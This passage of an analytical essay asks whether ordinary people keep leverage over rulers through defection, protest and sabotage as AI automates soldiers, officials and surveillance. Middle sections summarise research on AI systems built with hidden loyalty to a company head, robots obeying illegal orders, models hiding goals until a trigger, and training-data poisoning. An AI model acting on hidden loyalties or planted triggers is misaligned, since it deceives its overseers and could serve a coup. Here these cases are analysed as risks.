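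Iran's security forces did obey. Protests began there on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar closed their stalls after the currency fell to a record low. Within two weeks people were protesting in all 31 provinces, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Iran*. By 8 January the government had shut down almost all internet access and its forces were firing live ammunition at crowds.

By 18 January a monitoring group based in the United States had confirmed 3,919 deaths and was checking another 8,949, according to *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. The government acknowledged several thousand deaths. About 550 people had died in Iran's previous nationwide protests, in 2022. The shooting largely ended the demonstrations within days.

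The government had arranged its forces so that it did not need to trust all of them equally. It relied on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, created after the 1979 revolution to protect the new regime, and on the Guards' militia, the Basij. The regular army, which depends on conscripts, mainly guarded buildings. Up to 5,000 militiamen reportedly came from Iraq, and they had no ties to the people they faced. On 13 January, *Why Iran's clerical regime still holds as protests rage* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported no signs of a split in the security elite.

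Bangladesh's army could expect to survive Hasina's fall, and it did, whereas Iran's Revolutionary Guards could expect to lose everything if the Islamic Republic collapsed. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) argues more generally that competent armies often outlast the dictatorships they serve, so they have little reason to save a dictator unless the opposition threatens the whole elite. An analysis of the Iranian protests published by Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based abroad, likewise argues that officers would defect only if they were confident that their institution would survive. It adds that one commander's defection can spread within days, as it did in the Philippines in 1986, because the remaining troops then face armed men instead of unarmed civilians.

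Two cases cannot prove this explanation. Iran's government could also portray the protesters as foreign agents, since Israel and the United States openly supported them. And the protesters had no common leadership that could have promised officers a future.

Conscription seems to offer protesters little protection, although conscripts might be expected to hesitate before shooting at neighbours. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) describes a study of more than 36,000 protest events worldwide from 1997 to 2015. Conscript and volunteer armies that responded to protests were equally likely to use violence, and governments sent in conscript armies more often. One reason is that governments exempt or exclude groups they distrust. In Iran, religious minorities cannot hold leadership roles in the army, and wealthier families often pay bribes to keep their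 sons out of service.

Defection is nevertheless common when movements are large. Members of the security forces defected in about 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied, according to Levine's summary of their book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. In an earlier article of the same name, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) explained that soldiers worry more about the consequences of shooting unarmed people than of shooting rebels. Changing sides is also less dangerous if the other side isn't killing soldiers. However, the 60% figure does not show that large crowds cause defection, since people may join a protest because they see soldiers wavering.

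A single refusal rarely stops an order. On 18 May 1989, superiors told General Xu Qinxian to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), he replied that such an order should come from the state, not the Party, and that carrying it out might make him "a criminal in history". He asked his superiors to find someone else.

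The army dismissed Xu five days later, a military court sentenced him to five years in prison, and the 38th went into Beijing without him. The 38th was part of a force of tens of thousands of soldiers, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025). After Xu first refused, his superiors had pressed him into telephoning the order to his army's political commissar, though he still would not command the operation. A lone general, like a striker who is easy to replace, has little leverage. Waker-uz-Zaman had more because his generals had made the decision with him.

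### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to put down a revolt is also strong enough to bargain with the ruler or seize power. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models it as a problem for a rich elite that wants to prevent democracy. The elite can forgo repression and allow democracy. If it builds a strong army instead, it can either pay the soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive or pay them less and risk a coup. The elite accepts democracy when inequality is low, because voters would then take little from it, or when repression is likely to fail.

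A strong army keeps its leverage after the elite has gone. A new democracy wants to buy the soldiers' loyalty with a promise of good future pay, but they expect it to cut the army as soon as it safely can, so they have a reason to seize power first. This is another commitment problem. In the model, a foreign threat reduces it because a democracy that needs its army has a reason to keep paying. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, add that disloyal soldiers would have to defeat the state's enemy as well as overthrow the government, so a stronger enemy can make them more loyal.

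Elites in Guatemala and El Salvador created armies to control the poor, and those armies eventually grew strong enough to set up their own dictatorships. Costa Rica, by contrast, disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained democratic.

The dilemma also affects protesters, because an army that abandons the ruler may not hand power to them. In October 2025, after about two weeks of protests in Madagascar over power and water cuts, an army unit called CAPSAT sided with the protesters and President Andry Rajoelina fled. CAPSAT manages logistics, technical operations and personnel and is not a front-line combat unit, so its power may have come partly from work that the rest of the army needed. Its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became interim president, which put the country under military rule although the young protesters had demanded accountable government.

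Partial automation could worsen a ruler's dilemma before further automation removes it. Suppose a coup would be worth $10 billion to the soldiers who carried it out, has a 30% chance of success and brings them nothing if it fails. The ruler then has to offer the army $3 billion to make loyalty as attractive as a coup. With 100,000 soldiers, that is $30,000 each.

If machines replace 90,000 of the soldiers but the other 10,000 control the machines, the ruler still has to pay $3 billion, now $300,000 each, and plotters have fewer people to persuade. The remaining soldiers are in the same position as the last workers in a highly automated factory. They lose their leverage only when no group of them could turn the weapons on the ruler.

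### How AI could replace loyal people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could reach that point. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper identifies three dangers, all of which could affect established democracies.

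Institutions may openly build AI that is loyal to their leader. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which takes priority if they conflict, so in some situations the robots obey an illegal order. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots, because the head of state formally commands the armed forces and a demand for obedience would have sounded reasonable.

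The same could happen in the civil service. In another scenario, a popular president insists that AI systems throughout the government put presidential instructions first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president replaces human staff with AI. Resignation is powerful when a government struggles to fill the post, but if a more obedient system is ready to take over, resigning only removes someone the president would otherwise have had to dismiss.

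Hidden loyalty is the second danger. If AI systems do most of an AI company's research, the head of the company could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them ran an army's weapons. The army would test what it bought, but its inspectors might have weaker AI than the company and might not see how the company had trained the system. At the time of writing, researchers had built models that hid a goal until a chosen moment, though the deception was basic and easy to discover.

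Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. They might use it to hack robots already in service, or to design and build weapons without employees who could raise the alarm. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if the system were as efficient as the brain. The plotters would not need to control every weapon, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the fight.

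These scenarios illustrate what could happen, not how likely it is. Open loyalty to a leader is the most plausible because it requires no secrecy or technical surprise, and buyers usually want a machine that obeys them. Hidden loyalty depends on whether AI improves at concealing its aims faster than inspectors improve at finding them, which nobody knows yet. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but commanders may be reluctant to let a machine decide which orders are illegal.

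Automation could weaken the human check on rulers long before it replaces every soldier and official. When communist governments collapsed in 1989, both commanders and their subordinates resisted orders in Czechoslovakia, while in Romania the resistance came from subordinates. Machines will probably replace subordinates first. Only a few senior officers would then be able to refuse, and a ruler can choose them carefully, watch them closely and pay them well.

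### What armies and governments have automated

Iran's crackdown in January 2026 showed how much repression still depended on people. A government fighting for its survival had to deploy its regular Revolutionary Guard troops, mobilise a militia and bring in foreign fighters. Dispersing crowds, searching homes and guarding prisoners are physical work among uncooperative people, and robots cannot yet do it across a whole country.

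Armies have automated more of the work of fighting other armies. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with drones and ground robots but no infantry. In July 2025, another Ukrainian brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and robots. But people planned these operations and piloted, armed and repaired the machines. Software guides some drones through the last part of an attack if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

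So far, drones have mostly moved soldiers away from the front rather than replaced them. That distance could still make soldiers less likely to defect. The troops in Dhaka stood among the people they might have had to shoot, while a drone pilot sees targets on a screen and cannot talk to them.

Rules do not guarantee that people will keep making the decision to kill. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about whether Anthropic could stop the Pentagon from using the company's AI in autonomous weapons.

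Offices are easier to automate than battlefields, because officials spend much of their time reading records and making decisions about them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme showed what automation can do even without advanced AI. From 2015 the government used averaged annual income to calculate whether it had overpaid people on benefits, and demanded the money back. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 cases a year by hand, while the automated system could start that many in a week.

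The averages were wrong for people whose earnings varied, and the scheme was unlawful. Some staff objected, but the computer sent the demands whether or not they agreed. Clerks checking each case could have slowed the scheme by refusing to send demands they thought were wrong. Without them, people had to rely on judges, and the scheme continued until 2019, when a court case forced the government to abandon its method.

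Some governments have given AI more authority in name than in practice. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement. The decree that allowed this made Rama responsible for Diella's operation. Even where software does the paperwork, people still set its rules, handle appeals and enforce its decisions when others ignore them.

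### Preventing the crowd from forming

AI surveillance could protect a ruler from defection while the army is still entirely human, because soldiers who never face a crowd don't have to decide whether to fire on it. It can do this at several stages, starting with *detection*, or finding people's plans to gather before they carry them out.

Detection is most useful to a government that knows what to look for. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined Chinese social media posts from 2011 and found that censors left much harsh criticism of the government online. The censors concentrated on removing posts that might lead people to act together, even some that supported the government. This took many human readers. Language models can now read far more messages and recognise some of the hints and jokes that people use to get around lists of banned words.

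*Prediction* goes further and picks out people who have not done anything yet. In Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Muslim population, police used a system that combined data from checkpoints, phones and other records. Human Rights Watch analysed the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that it treated some lawful behaviour as suspicious, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours. According to a leaked police bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in part of the region during one week in June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to the "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

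Predictions like these will mostly flag people who aren't organisers, because organisers are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning a protest, and a system correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. In a city of a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 organisers and about 10,000 others. A court that required evidence would throw out nearly all of these cases, but a government willing to detain innocent people could remove almost every organiser by detaining everyone flagged.

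Removing a few people may be enough to prevent a mass protest. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who differ in how many others have to act before they will. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If police make a *targeted arrest* of the second person beforehand, the first protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two.

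Real crowds are less fragile, since many people have similar thresholds, and an arrest can itself provoke a protest. But the example shows why information can replace force. A government that knows who is likely to join early can prevent a large demonstration with only a few police, so it relies on fewer people who might refuse orders.

*Deterrence* works on people the police never visit. A large crowd used to make its members safer, because police could catch only some of them. If the police can arrest 500 people, a member of a crowd of 1,000 has a 50% chance of arrest, but in a crowd of 100,000 the chance is 0.5%. If cameras can identify 60% of the faces and police can call at people's homes over the following months, the risk could approach 60% however many people turn out. In Iran, security forces followed the January shootings with night raids, disappearances and mass detentions, according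 to CIVICUS Lens.

Arresting 60,000 people would still take a lot of police and prison space, but a government can impose some punishments by computer. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, China, turned the COVID health codes of 1,317 bank customers red. Many wanted to protest because banks had frozen their savings. A red code barred them from public transport and most public places, so nobody had to confront them in the street.

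After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials for misusing the codes. About 1,000 depositors still protested in the city in July. Men in plain clothes beat some of them, but the authorities soon announced that repayments would begin. The depositors had no weapons and did no work that the banks needed, but they could still embarrass a government that wanted to look competent.

### Did surveillance reduce protest in China?

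In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure the effect of face recognition. They collected records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and of nearly three million government purchases between 2013 and 2019. In the quarter after unrest in their area, local governments bought more face-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

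Beraja and colleagues used the weather to study how face recognition affects unrest, because weather makes protest more or less likely and local officials do not control it. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading, since local governments bought it where they expected trouble. In places that had invested more in face recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. Repression also helped to pay for better technology. Companies produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before, and they became more likely to export.

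This is good evidence that the cameras, or something that came with them, made protest less likely. It can't fully separate the two, since a local government that buys cameras may also improve its policing or censorship. The data on unrest come from news reports, which may miss protests where officials control information well. The data also end in 2020, before language models could read messages on a large scale.

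An earlier study, Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), addresses more directly whether surveillance makes governments treat people worse. Xu compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county acquired one, its government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If Xu is right, surveillance reduces the power relevance even of people who never protest, because the government has less need to keep them content.

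Later events show that surveillance has not stopped people from gathering. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against COVID restrictions. Police traced many of them afterwards, partly through their phones. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and economic damage gave it other reasons to do so. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 937 acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier. Most were about economic grievances such as unpaid wages and unfinished homes.

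China's surveillance may therefore be better at keeping protests small and separate than at preventing them. That would still protect the national government, which can tolerate a dispute at one factory more easily than a nationwide movement. Violence has not permanently stopped protests in Iran either. Iranians protested again in February and March 2026, and a third wave began on 17 November.

### The people behind the machines

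Even a fully automated force would need people to build, program and maintain it, and they could refuse. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) accepts this but points out that programmers and electricians can justify their work more easily than soldiers who have to shoot protesters. A technician who services a drone may not know where it will fly next.

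Timing also weakens the technicians' position. The worst of Iran's violence ended the protests in a few days, while a maintenance strike might take weeks to ground a fleet of drones. To stop a massacre, technicians would have to refuse before it began or be able to disable the machines immediately. They would have more influence over a ruler who had to keep repressing people for years.

Surveillance also cannot save a ruler whose forces refuse to act on it. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but security forces did not fire when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Nepstad, in *Nonviolent Revolutions*, compares East Germany's revolution with the movement that China's army had crushed four months earlier. Automated surveillance and automated force are therefore more dangerous together than separately, because surveillance keeps most people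 at home and machines stop those who come out anyway.

A ruler may have good reason to fear such a force. An AI system could be secretly loyal to the company that built it, a foreign government, or an official who had access to its training. Hackers might take it over, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended. The ruler would then face the guardianship dilemma with AI instead of the army. A cautious ruler could keep human soldiers as a safeguard, or buy AI from rival suppliers so that one system could check another, much as Iran keeps two armed forces.

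This fear could delay automation, but it would not necessarily help the public. If a ruler worries about an AI supplier, the supplier gains leverage. Ordinary people benefit only if the ruler responds by relying on large numbers of them again, but a small, well-paid human guard would be cheaper.

Protesters can also use AI to translate messages, check rumours, summarise long discussions and help inexperienced organisers plan. Even without much help from AI, online coordination can achieve a lot. In September 2025, after an uprising brought down Nepal's government, protesters used a server on the chat platform Discord to debate who should lead the country next and to choose a candidate, Sushila Karki, who became interim prime minister.

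But the two sides do not have equal access to the network. A government can read messages on platforms it controls, pretend to be a protester and, as in Iran, switch off the internet. An AI model running on a laptop would keep working during a shutdown. Its owner could use it to write a leaflet or plan a route through the city, but not to find out whether anyone else was going to come.

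## Sabotage and other deliberate damage

A saboteur can act alone, whereas a striker needs colleagues to stop work too and a protester needs a crowd. A saboteur can also damage a target that needs nothing from them, so sabotage could in principle remain possible after every job is automated. A factory run entirely by machines has no workers who could strike, but somebody could still damage the machines. The owner can guard them, repair them or give people a reason to leave them alone. Sabotage gives people leverage only if guarding and repairing the machines costs enough to make the owner consider giving them that reason.

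### When damage becomes leverage

To win a concession, saboteurs have to make a demand that the company could meet, such as a pay rise or the removal of a particular machine. A company that suffers an unexplained attack can only improve its security.

Saboteurs also have to be able to stop the damage once the company gives in, because otherwise the company gains nothing by giving in. This is harder for them than for strikers. A union can end a strike even if a few members stay at home, but a few people who reject a settlement can continue the sabotage. Saboteurs also have to hide from the police, which makes it hard to negotiate or to prove that they speak for anyone else.

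Finally, the target must be unable to protect itself cheaply. Suppose a company with many similar sites suffers six successful attacks a year. Each stops a site for ten days at a loss of $5 million a day, for a total of $300 million a year. Better monitoring would prevent four of the six. Spare capacity at other sites would make up 80% of the output lost in the remaining two, and faster repairs would halve each stoppage. Together these measures would reduce the annual loss to $10 million. If they cost $50 million a year, the company would concede at most $60 million a year to be left alone, rather than $300 million.

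### What the Luddites won

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mainly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) describes aims more specific than the dislike of technology that their name now suggests. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, knitters wanted the hosiers, the merchants who employed them, to restore the old piece rates and stop using wide frames to make cheap, inferior stockings. The knitters often left ordinary frames alone.

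Strikes were risky because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned collective bargaining by trade unions, as *The Pentrich Rising* explains. Whether a strike could work also depended on who owned the machines. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) quotes an 1814 letter in which Nottingham's town clerk wrote that one firm was vulnerable if its knitters simply stopped work, because most of them owned their frames. Most firms rented frames to their knitters, which gave the firms much more control, and the clerk thought that breaking the frames was probably the best way to coerce them. Frame-breaking, which Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot", also prevented strike-breakers from using the machines.

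Frame-breaking won concessions at first. In March 1811 a crowd broke 50 frames in the village of Arnold, and about two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have lasted through the summer. After more attacks in November, some hosiers agreed to pay sixpence more for each pair of black silk stockings. The workers published an address thanking these firms by name, implying that their property would now be safe. A declaration from "Ned Lud's Office" also disowned gangs who were robbing people under the pretence of breaking frames. The movement was trying to show that it controlled the damage and could stop it.

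But the hosiers could not control one another. Those who paid the agreed prices had to compete with others who did not, and the attacks resumed.

In Yorkshire the conflict was more directly about machines. Croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted employers to take down the shearing frames that were replacing them. By early April 1812, most of the small workshops that had bought frames had either dismantled them or lost them to the Luddites. But William Cartwright had fortified his large mill at Rawfolds and had soldiers inside. The Luddites' attack on the mill that month failed, and two of them died of their wounds.

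The large mills could therefore keep their machines and undercut the small workshops that had given in. Some croppers turned to murder. Attackers shot and killed William Horsfall, who had put cannon in his mill, as he rode home from market. The *Leeds Mercury* suggested that they had attacked him because his premises were too well defended.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808, according to Hobsbawm. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. People who might have informed on a neighbour refused to send him to the gallows, so the law did not make it easier to catch anyone. But the law and the extra troops together frightened the movement in Nottinghamshire. The knitters asked Parliament to regulate their trade instead, but continuing violence helped their opponents, and the House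 of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

The Luddites won some temporary pay rises and delayed some machines. At Middleton in Lancashire, the defenders of a weaving factory killed five attackers. A crowd came back the next day and destroyed the owner's house, and the firm soon announced that it would stop using its power looms. The country had roughly 30,000 stocking frames, and Knitting Together, a website on the history of the knitting industry, estimates that Luddites smashed 1,000 of them between 1811 and 1817.

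Machine-breaking achieved more in other periods. Miners in Northumberland won a substantial pay rise in the 1740s after riots in which they burned pit machinery. The Swing rioters of 1830 soon lost the higher wages they had won, but Hobsbawm notes that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Employers give way more easily when they have little to lose by it, and some farmers had even left their machines outside for the rioters to break. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of this success was due to the workers and how much to employers who had never been keen on the machines.

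### Riots and political reform

Deliberate damage can also put pressure on a government. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, which seems to be evidence against using such damage, but they classed a campaign as violent only if it was an armed conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A movement whose members threw stones and burned police cars could count as nonviolent.

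In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) studied "unarmed collective violence", which they define as damage to people or property by groups of civilians without firearms or explosives. Using news reports from 103 nondemocracies between 1990 and 2004, they examined whether protests in one month made political liberalisation more likely in the next. They counted a country as liberalising if it rose by at least three points on a 21-point scale of democracy, which happened 88 times.

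An increase of one standard deviation in the number of riots was associated with about an 8% higher chance of liberalisation, compared with 13% for a category that combined property damage with political graffiti and 15% for picketing and marches. These estimates are too uncertain to show which tactic works best. Riots did not seem to make a marked loss of political freedom more likely the following month, but the data contain only 20 such losses, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

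The effects of riots are also difficult to separate from those of the peaceful protests around them. When Kadivar and Ketchley included violent and nonviolent protest in the same model, the effect of violence was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that something else, such as a weakening regime, could have caused both the riots and the reforms. In a separate review of 82 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010, they found that unarmed violence was part of the movement for democracy in 30 of them, but they do not claim that it caused those transitions.

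Their best evidence of how damage might help comes from Egypt in 2011. While television showed peaceful crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square, residents elsewhere burned down between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations. Commanders pulled the police off the streets, and many officers then refused to come to work because they feared further attacks. Their absence allowed protesters to occupy the squares.

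Sabotage worked in Egypt by causing defection. The burned buildings harmed the government less than the absence of the frightened officers who had worked in them. A police force of cameras, drones and robots would lose equipment in such an attack, but the remaining machines would keep working, so Egypt's experience is a poor guide to what riots could achieve against one. Even against human police, the gains lasted only until the army took power in 2013.

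### How many workers are sabotaging AI?

In an April 2026 survey, 29% of employees and 44% of Generation Z workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy (Angelo, 2026, *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, Fortune). Much of what the survey counted was not sabotage, so these figures are weaker evidence of a large new Luddite movement than they appear.

Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, ran the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they questioned 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives. Their examples of sabotage included entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. Some employees also admitted to tampering with performance reviews or doing poor work to make AI look ineffective.

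An employee who pastes a confidential document into an unapproved chatbot may be breaking the rules and endangering the company, but is probably trying to get work done. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had put proprietary information into public AI tools, while 29% admitted sabotage, so some of the 35% evidently didn't think of it as sabotage. The survey covered only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it left out anyone who had refused to use it at all.

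The previous year's edition gives a better idea of how common deliberate obstruction is. It put the sabotage figure at 31%, but only around one in ten employees had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI, according to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*. In the 2026 survey, 30% of the self-described saboteurs said they did it because they feared AI would take their job, which is a similar share of all employees (about 9%). Others were worried about security or thought their company's AI strategy was bad.

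Writer, which sells companies software for controlling how their staff use AI, has an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, even one in ten would be a lot of people if they acted together, though they don't appear to be doing so. An employee who secretly does bad work makes no demand, so the employer has nothing to concede and may conclude that the employee is bad at the job. In the survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off people who could not or would not use AI.

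Secret resistance might still slow automation by making AI look less useful than it is. Nearly half the executives called AI adoption a massive disappointment, so some of them may be as easy to discourage as the farmers of 1830. But workers can also make AI look more useful than it is. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a June 2026 Software Finder survey of 1,005 American workers, in which 13% said they had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. A manager who believed them would credit the AI with their work and might decide that the company needed fewer people.

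### Attacks on AI and its training data

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, not only the technology itself. If so, sabotage might increase well before AI removes people's other forms of leverage. Attacks in 2025 and 2026 caused some serious damage but gave the public little influence over AI.

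In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people burned at least five of Waymo's driverless taxis, roughly 0.3% of its fleet of about 1,500. The company temporarily stopped serving the affected part of the city. The protesters' demands had nothing to do with Waymo.

An arson attack on Berlin's power supply in January 2026 did far more harm. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity in freezing weather, some for more than four days. A far-left group claimed responsibility and complained about fossil fuels and AI's energy use. The attack forced elderly people to leave their unheated homes but did not force any AI company to change its plans. The German government offered a reward of €1 million for information about the attackers.

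The most direct attack on computing infrastructure was an act of war in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Banks and other customers lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. The attack showed that data centres are physically vulnerable, but it required a state's weapons, and Amazon's customers could use computers elsewhere.

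In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. As with the shooting of Horsfall, better protection for machines could lead attackers to target people instead. The attackers would then lose public sympathy, and the machines would be just as useful as before.

Spoiling training data is a less violent form of sabotage, and it has come closer to meeting the conditions for leverage. Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, subtly changes images so that a model trained on many of them learns the wrong things. Its makers want to make unlicensed art so expensive to train on that companies would rather pay artists for a licence, which is a clear demand that a company could meet. But in 2025 another group of researchers presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade-treated images 99.98% of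 the time and could remove much of the protection. Companies that can filter out the damage cheaply have little reason to pay artists.

Other research suggests that filtering will not always be easy. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in language models of several sizes. The largest model needed no more malicious documents than the smallest, though it had trained on more than 20 times as much data. But the flaw only made the models produce gibberish when given a particular phrase, and the largest model was much smaller than leading commercial systems. The experiment did not show that an outsider could get the documents into a company's training data or that the flaw would survive later safety training.

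In January 2026, a group that said it included employees of AI companies launched Poison Fountain, a project that encourages website owners to feed bad data to the programs that collect text for AI training. Its organisers wanted to damage AI systems, not to bargain with the companies that make them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has affected any commercial model. If it has, the companies have a good reason to improve their filters but nobody to settle with. Withholding data is a separate form of pressure, because it relies on what AI still needs from people.

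### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

These attacks are limited evidence of what people could do with much more capable AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways such systems could upset the balance between a state and its society. It takes its terms from a 2019 book by Acemoglu and Robinson, who argued that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan", too powerful for society to control, or an "absent Leviathan", too weak to govern.

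AI could produce an absent Leviathan by giving small groups abilities that once required a large organisation. A few people might direct thousands of AI agents, disguise their finances and communications, and create false identities. Even if nobody tried to hide, billions of agents acting for their users could generate more activity than a government could follow. Attackers also have a long-standing advantage, because they can choose one weak point while defenders have to protect them all. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases, but the campaign needed far less human labour than similar ones once did.

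AI could help defenders prevent sabotage and recover from it. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make monitoring much cheaper, because a model could watch camera footage continuously instead of a person reviewing it after a crime. AI can also find weaknesses before an attacker does. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had put into real software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A software company can send a repair to all its customers at almost no cost, though they still have to install it. Robots could also speed up physical repairs, and owners who can build machines cheaply can afford to keep spares.

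The effect of these advantages on saboteurs' leverage depends on which side improves faster. In the invented example above, monitoring, spare capacity and faster repairs together cut the company's losses by a factor of 30. If AI allowed saboteurs to make 30 times as many attacks, losses would return to $300 million a year, or more once the spare capacity ran out. The balance will also vary by type of attack. Defenders can copy a software repair in seconds but may wait months to replace a large piece of equipment.

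Power relevance depends less on the average balance between attack and defence than on the balance between ordinary people and those who run the system. Governments and AI companies are likely to have the most capable models first, and can stop the models they offer to the public from helping with attacks. A small hospital might become easier to attack while a well-guarded data centre became harder. AI could therefore make sabotage more common while reducing the public's leverage over the most powerful targets. Saboteurs would also have to keep improving as the target grew richer just to maintain their leverage, as Mohseni's bargaining model implies.

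A victory for attackers would not necessarily help the public either. A state too weak to protect its power stations would also struggle to pay pensions or enforce a labour law, so it could promise concessions but not deliver them. It might also respond to the threat with mass surveillance, in which case the fear of a state too weak to keep order would help to create a despotic state.

### The power to cause a catastrophe

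Advanced AI might give a few people the means to cause mass deaths. Fear of such an attack would be a poor protection against mistreatment, though in theory it could force governments and companies to treat everyone decently even if nobody needed anyone's work.

Few people would have the power to threaten a catastrophe, and they could use it for their own benefit. North Korea's nuclear weapons help protect its government from foreign attack, but they give ordinary North Koreans no say in how that government treats them. The threat is also too large for most disputes. It is hard to believe that people would cause a catastrophe that would kill them in order to get higher pensions, and the same problem applies to Acemoglu and Robinson's example of citizens who threaten to blow up the world. Someone who didn't mind dying would be more convincing, but would be unlikely to represent the public.

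Giving the power to more people would be worse. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them would do it is about 63% within a year and more than 99.9% within ten years. Any government that wanted its population to survive would have to stop people from acquiring that power, and most citizens would want it to.

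Attempts to prevent deliberate attacks could take away the freedoms people use to organise peacefully. In 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Most of the victims were passengers with no influence over the government. Japan later executed 13 members of the group, and a law passed in 1999 still allows the authorities to monitor its successors. A more destructive attack, or a credible threat of one, could lead a government to monitor everybody.

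A strike is much harder to organise than an act of sabotage because thousands of people may have to agree to it. This difficulty also protects the public, since no single person can call a general strike against everyone else.

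## What AI systems still need from people

Strikes and other forms of withdrawal could still disrupt AI systems, because they depend heavily on human work. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that sustaining the current ones takes tens of millions of people. She gave this figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Many of these people, such as miners and power station staff, probably don't think of themselves as AI workers.

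If the people AI systems still need could act together, they would have leverage over the whole AI economy, whether its human owners were directing it or AI systems were pursuing their own aims.

### The supply chain

Losing some of the things AI systems need would impair them within minutes, while other losses would take years to matter. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| What AI needs | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | What could replace them |
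|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Staff of a few manufacturers; governments that license exports | Months, since existing chips keep working | Robots in chip plants; rival suppliers, slowly |
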